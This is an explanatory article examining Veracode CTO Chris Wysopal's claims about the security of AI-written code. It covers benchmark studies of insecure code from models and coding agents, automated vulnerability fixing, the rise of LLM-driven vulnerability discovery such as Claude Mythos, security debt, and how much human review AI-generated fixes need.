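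Other researchers have compared AI-assisted and human code more closely. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others. In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2023), Asare, Nagappan and Asokan took real programs in which people had introduced vulnerabilities and asked Copilot to write the same lines. They report that Copilot reproduced the flaw about 33% of the time and the later human fix about 25% of the time.

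Together with the Stanford result, these results make "similar" a reasonable, perhaps slightly generous, description of the assistants of 2021 and 2022, but they don't show that it is still accurate. Opus 5.5 fails about half as many of Veracode's tasks as Opus 4.1 did, and there's no reason to think human programmers improved that much in a year. The best models may now write safer short functions than the average developer. Veracode could test this by giving its 80 tasks to a few dozen developers.

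### Whole programs and coding agents

In 2023, developers commonly used AI to fill in a single function. Many now give a whole job to a coding agent, an AI system that reads a project's files, edits them and runs tests. An agent can look up where data comes from, which a model can't do in Veracode's tasks, but it also makes many more decisions that could go wrong. Veracode says in its July 2026 release that it tested raw models without agents, extra tools or human review.

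Independent tests from 2025 suggest that longer jobs are harder to do securely. For *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) gave models 392 tasks writing the server side of web applications, then attacked the resulting programs. This avoids relying on a scanner, because a successful attack proves the flaw is real. They broke into about half of the programs that worked correctly. Reminding the models about security made the programs safer, but fewer of them worked.

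In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested agents on 200 requests for new features in real open-source projects. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 produced a working solution 61% of the time, but a secure, working one only 10.5% of the time. The same model scored 53% on Veracode's test. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues picked requests where human programmers had already introduced a vulnerability. Still, the 10.5% result doesn't support the hope that access to the whole project is enough to make AI-written code secure.

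Giving the agents hints about the likely vulnerability didn't solve the problem in that study. *SecureAgentBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found no significant improvement from explicit security instructions, and the best agent it tested produced correct and secure code in 15.2% of 105 tasks. Veracode recommends such instructions in its May 2026 article and says they improve results, but gives no figures. The agents in both studies ran on 2025 models, so current models would probably do better.

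## How does he think security testing should change?

Wysopal wants companies to automate fixing vulnerabilities as well as finding them. In 2024 and 2025 he recommended using static analysis to find a flaw and an LLM to fix it. AI systems then became very good at finding flaws too, and in his 2026 articles he wrote more about how a company should control the code that AI writes and repairs.

### From months to minutes

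Wysopal wants a tool to find each flaw and recommend a fix, which somebody then reviews and tests. This would replace a process in which somebody finds the flaw, judges how serious it is, writes a ticket for the development team, trains a developer and waits for a manual fix. A slide from his Black Hat talk, *From HAL to HALT*, compares the two processes and gives the time as minutes for the first and months for the second.

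Wysopal told the audience, "We need to use GenAI to fix the code," according to SC Media. He considered ChatGPT "nowhere near reliable enough" for this and wanted a model trained to do it. The slides call the planned model a "Fix LLM," and Mitchell quotes Wysopal as saying, "We are working on training LLMs to fix code." SC Media seems to have misunderstood this, because it says the model would only check code for errors.

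Mitchell also quotes him as saying that automated fixing is "the only way to fix this", which is too strong. A company can also prevent flaws, for example by choosing a model that writes fewer of them or a web framework that makes unsafe code hard to write. Wysopal himself recommends approved frameworks and secure defaults in a 2026 article for CyberScoop.

### How Veracode Fix works

Veracode sells a product built on this idea, Veracode Fix, which Wysopal described on Strike Graph's podcast in September 2025. In the online shop example, the model would use the static analysis report and the surrounding code to propose the version with the question mark, and the developer would then check the patch. A second scan can confirm that the flaw is gone, but only an ordinary test will show whether customers can still find their orders.

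Veracode trained the model on code samples from its testing business. Its tool had already sorted them into good and bad, and people had reviewed the results. The model learned to turn known bad patterns into known good ones. Wysopal said it covered "10 or 15" types of flaw in about 15 languages. That makes at most about 225 combinations, few enough for people to check the model's work on each. He said nobody could do the same for a model that answers questions about everything, and he expected more small models that do one thing well.

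Wysopal didn't say how often the fixes work. The host, Justin Beals, told listeners that Veracode's study had shown specialised models to "dramatically outperform" general ones, but the study tested how models complete code, not how they repair it. General models have also improved a lot since Wysopal dismissed ChatGPT as a repair tool in 2024. A fair test would run Veracode Fix and a current general model on the same few hundred flaws.

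### Should developers use ChatGPT?

In summer 2024, Wysopal gave two pieces of advice that seem to contradict each other. "Go ahead, use your ChatGPT," he told Tanium, because general models contain the most information about writing code in many languages. But at Black Hat, SC Media reported, he said developers with questions should still look at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and added, "Don't let them use ChatGPT."

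Wysopal's first piece of advice, to ignore the fact that ChatGPT writes vulnerable code, applied only if companies tested and fixed that code, as they already had to do with their developers' own work. ChatGPT's answers to developers' questions don't go through that testing. If ChatGPT gives a developer bad advice about which users may see an order, static analysis probably won't catch the resulting flaw. Wysopal's slides also included the Purdue study of ChatGPT's mistakes.

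This doesn't remove the conflict completely. The answer to a programmer's question is often code, and code from Stack Overflow can be insecure too. Still, he seems to have relaxed. By September 2025 he thought LLMs were better than ordinary search engines for looking things up, partly because search engines did it poorly.

### Why he trusted LLMs to fix but not to find

People ask Wysopal why they can't have an LLM write code, find the vulnerabilities in it and fix them. He answered on the same podcast that static analysis was already better at finding vulnerabilities. Veracode had refined its tool for 20 years, and its experiments with LLMs hadn't produced anything better. But he said LLMs were "really good at fixing code" once they were given the location and type of the problem.

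He explained this by the amount of code involved. LLMs read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A fix usually concerns one small block of code, "maybe 10,000 tokens or something". A search for flaws may have to cover hundreds of thousands of lines, because dangerous data can enter in one part of a program and do harm in another. He said that could be millions of tokens, which even the largest models struggled with. At ten tokens a line, a 300,000-line program is three million tokens, 300 times as many as the fix.

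That is a good argument about cost but a weaker one about ability, because it assumes that the model has to read the whole program at once. Human researchers instead pick a promising place to start and follow the data from there. Fixes are also not always local, since repairing a cross-site scripting flaw can depend on what other functions do. Static analysis can supply some of that information, which is a good reason to combine it with a model.

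### What Claude Opus and Mythos changed

LLMs made his claim about finding vulnerabilities out of date within months. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (February 2026) quoted Anthropic's account of how its model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for flaws. The model studied past fixes to find similar, uncorrected mistakes, looked for patterns that tend to cause problems, and worked out what input would break a piece of logic. It found serious vulnerabilities in some of the most heavily tested projects, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades.

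In April, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public because of its ability to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave a limited group of technology companies access so they could repair their software first. By November, the security company Chainguard was reporting that a six-hour run of Mythos had found over a dozen confirmed flaws in a single open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Most of the flaws would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine without logging in.

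After results like these, the claim that static analysis is "better at finding vulnerabilities than an LLM" no longer holds in general, though none of them compares the two methods on the same code. Anthropic's February account contrasts Opus with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Static analysis may still be the better choice for checking every small change, since it is cheap to run and gives the same answer each time. Wysopal had also allowed for future improvement on the podcast, where he said "someday we'll get better at finding".

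Veracode was slower to adjust than Wysopal's caveat might suggest. *Surviving the Vulnpocalypse* (2026), a company article that discusses Mythos at length, argues that LLMs are good at finding simple flaws and poor at finding complex ones. As evidence, it gives the pass rates from Veracode's code-writing test. But that test measures how securely models write code, and a model that forgets a safeguard while writing may well notice the gap when asked to look for one.

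### "We are compressing time"

Veracode's *The Security Debt Demolition Guide* (2026) introduces Mythos and then quotes Wysopal as if he were commenting on it: "We are compressing time." He wrote those words in a Veracode article about RSA Conference 2026, which took place in March, before Mythos was announced. The article doesn't mention Mythos. He probably published it before Veracode's post on the model, because SecuritySenses lists the company's posts newest first and places the article below that post, in April.

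Nor does Wysopal name Mythos in his CyberScoop article. He may have discussed it elsewhere, but the quotation isn't a response to it.

One question from a panel Wysopal moderated was whether generative AI brings new risk or mainly speeds up the discovery of old problems. He took the second view. Companies were finding years of hidden flaws within months, he wrote, which felt like a sudden jump in risk even though the flaws were old. He reported that security chiefs and policy people were discussing a coming "vulnpocalypse", in which LLMs would systematically uncover such flaws. If that happened, he wrote, 2026 could be the year when companies had to deal with much of what had accumulated.

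The *Demolition Guide* slightly changes the meaning of Wysopal's words by applying them to vulnerabilities that teams already know about but have been "deferring, deprioritizing, or simply ignoring". He was writing about flaws nobody had noticed. The two need different responses, since a company can start fixing known flaws today but has to find the others before it can schedule repairs.

His answer and his main argument, that AI coding tools create more flaws, can both be true, but they also lead to different forecasts. Old code contains a finite number of flaws, so a surge of discoveries should eventually subside. It won't subside if developers keep adding new flaws faster than anyone fixes them.

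### Is fixing still the bottleneck?

As vulnerabilities become easier to find, the other half of his 2025 claim, that they need to be fixed faster, becomes more important. SRLabs, a security research company, points out that LLMs have made both code and security findings easier to produce, and that neither makes anyone safer. Somebody still has to confirm each finding, decide what matters, write the fix and release it, and users have to install it. An article abstract in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) also calls for faster remediation and sustained investment in automated repair.

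*There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly security releases averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories before June 2026. September's release had 975 and October's had 1,415. The counts don't show how many of these flaws AI found, but they do suggest that a rich software maker can greatly speed up its repairs when it has to. Every customer then has to test and install far more fixes, so some of the delay moves from Microsoft to its customers.

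In ITPro's *Enterprises still can't get a handle on software security debt*, Wysopal said that security debt was growing "despite marginal gains in fix rates". The *Demolition Guide* reports that organisations take 358 days to fix half the flaws in third-party and open-source components, 115 days longer than the overall average. It recommends fewer than 90 days for critical flaws.

A tool that rewrites a few lines of a company's own code does little for third-party components. The company usually needs a corrected version from the component's maintainers, and then has to check that its own program still works with it. Since third-party code accounts for most critical security debt, the kind of automated fixing Wysopal described on the podcast addresses the smaller part of that debt.

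### What went wrong with "shift left"

For more than a decade, application security companies, including Veracode, have told customers to "shift left", which means checking for flaws earlier in development. A flaw is cheaper to fix while the developer is still writing the code than after release.

Wysopal thinks companies did only part of this. In his CyberScoop article, he says many moved findings closer to developers without also moving enough "ownership, automation, and remediation capacity". Developers got more alerts, and security teams got a better view of risks they still couldn't reduce. He wants early checks to come with the authority to block a release and the means to repair the code. Veracode's marketing still used the old slogan in November 2025, when SecuritySenses posted a description of a video in which he would share advice on "shifting security left".

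Veracode's *AI, Application Security, and the Illusion of Control* makes the same criticism more harshly in a section on the end of "shift left" as the industry knew it. Its author admits to believing 15 years earlier that awareness was the bottleneck and that training and tools would eliminate most of the problem. The author now blames deadlines, incentives and a lack of automation.

The post shares wording with Wysopal's CyberScoop article, which suggests that he wrote it. But no byline confirms this, and a company's writers often reuse each other's phrases, so the change of mind can't be attributed to him. His own statements from 2024 show only that he didn't expect much from training by then. He told Tanium that companies weren't giving developers the kind of intense training that would make them write secure code all the time. His months-long workflow included a training step, which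 he left out of the one that takes minutes.

### His programme for AI-written code

In the CyberScoop article, Wysopal tells chief information security officers to treat AI-written code as "untrusted until proven otherwise". He says a company has to control what a coding tool produces, not just approve the tool.

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks an AI tool for a page that displays an order. Under Wysopal's scheme, the automated release process would scan the page for vulnerabilities and check any outside packages it uses. AI tools sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and attackers can publish malicious ones under similar names. If the page failed either check, the process would block its release until someone dealt with the problem.

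The shop would also keep a record of the policies it applied, the tests it ran, the vulnerabilities it fixed, the risks it accepted and the approvals it gave. If a flaw got through, the shop could show that it had managed the risk according to its policy. Wysopal says many organisations can track what their AI tools produce but can't show how they secured it.

The value of such a record depends on the tests behind it. If the order page displays whichever order number appears in the web address, a customer could change the number and read a stranger's order. Wysopal says that AI tools reproduce this type of flaw, and that they often lack information about a company's rules on who may see what. A standard static analysis tool lacks that information too, so it could pass the page and leave the shop with a record of a test that missed the flaw. To catch it, someone has to write a test in which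 one customer requests another's order.

It is also unclear why AI-written code should get special treatment. In his main argument, Wysopal assumes that AI code is no worse than human code line for line, and in 2024 he compared ignoring an AI tool's flaws to ignoring a developer's. By that reasoning, a company should test all code equally. This would also be easier, because many files now mix AI and human code, and it can be hard to tell afterwards who wrote which line.

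The best argument for extra caution is that developers may accept AI-written code without understanding it. On the RSA panel, Dave Aitel of OpenAI countered that developers had never really understood the systems they were shipping. Wysopal called this the best line of the session, but replied in his article that the lack of understanding used to have limits and can now spread much faster.

### How much human review is worth the delay?

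Wysopal finds it odd that developers who let AI write their code often won't let it repair the code without human review. He writes in CyberScoop that this slows one of the best ways of keeping up with new flaws "down to human speed". He wants an "acceptable balance between risk and speed" but doesn't say what that balance would be.

He goes further than his employer here. *Surviving the Vulnpocalypse* says people must still review AI-suggested fixes and should never merge AI-generated code automatically without a security review. The *Demolition Guide* also has people review the fixes, and suggests that teams spend 10% to 15% of their development time working through old flaws this way. His own 2024 workflow also included a review step.

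Review may take less time than he implies. If a developer needs ten minutes to check a fix, 150 fixes a month take 25 hours and 500 take about 83, or half of one person's working month. Writing those fixes by hand would take far longer. Delay is probably the bigger problem, because a fix that takes ten minutes to check can sit in a queue for two weeks while the application stays open to attack.

The developers also have some reason to be cautious. A bad patch can break a working program or leave the flaw in place, and the coding agents in the 2025 studies often failed to write code that was both correct and secure. A company could start by skipping human review for small, standard repairs, such as the shop's database query, as long as a new scan and the program's own tests both pass. It could keep human review for changes to logins, payments and access rules, where a passing test is weaker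 evidence that the fix is right.

### Could AI agents do the whole job?

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* describes a future in which AI agents continuously scan commercial and custom software and patch vulnerabilities as soon as they find them. Little of Wysopal's original division of labour would remain. Defenders gain the advantage if AI can also write patches more reliably and test them in a copy of the real system. Otherwise, attackers can still exploit a vulnerability between its discovery and its repair.

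The article calls this a "truly optimistic" future and names a legal obstacle. Software makers now decide when to issue patches, so customers would need different licence terms to have their own agents repair a commercial product. The repaired version might also not work with the maker's next update. Neither problem applies to a company's own code, so agents will probably take over repairs there first.

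SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Won't Kill AppSec; However, It Will Force Security to Scale* predicts that application security teams will survive but switch to continuous discovery and simulated attacks throughout development. This is close to what Wysopal recommends, and it allows for any tool that finds flaws well, including an LLM.

Veracode has started to blend the two approaches. The *Illusion of Control* post says the industry will need AI, perhaps coding agents, to detect vulnerabilities as well as fix them. In June 2026, Sohail Iqbal presented "AI-powered static analysis" alongside models built to fix code, according to SecuritySenses' *Cyber Sessions with Sohail Iqbal, CISO at Veracode*. He said detection was improving but fixing flaws at scale remained the biggest challenge.

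A separate scanner could still be useful even with capable agents. An agent that gets the shop's access rules wrong when it writes a page may make the same mistake when it checks the page, and a company that has to prove what it tested needs reproducible results. These reasons support some kind of independent check, but a second AI system from another company might do that job as well as Veracode's static analysis does.
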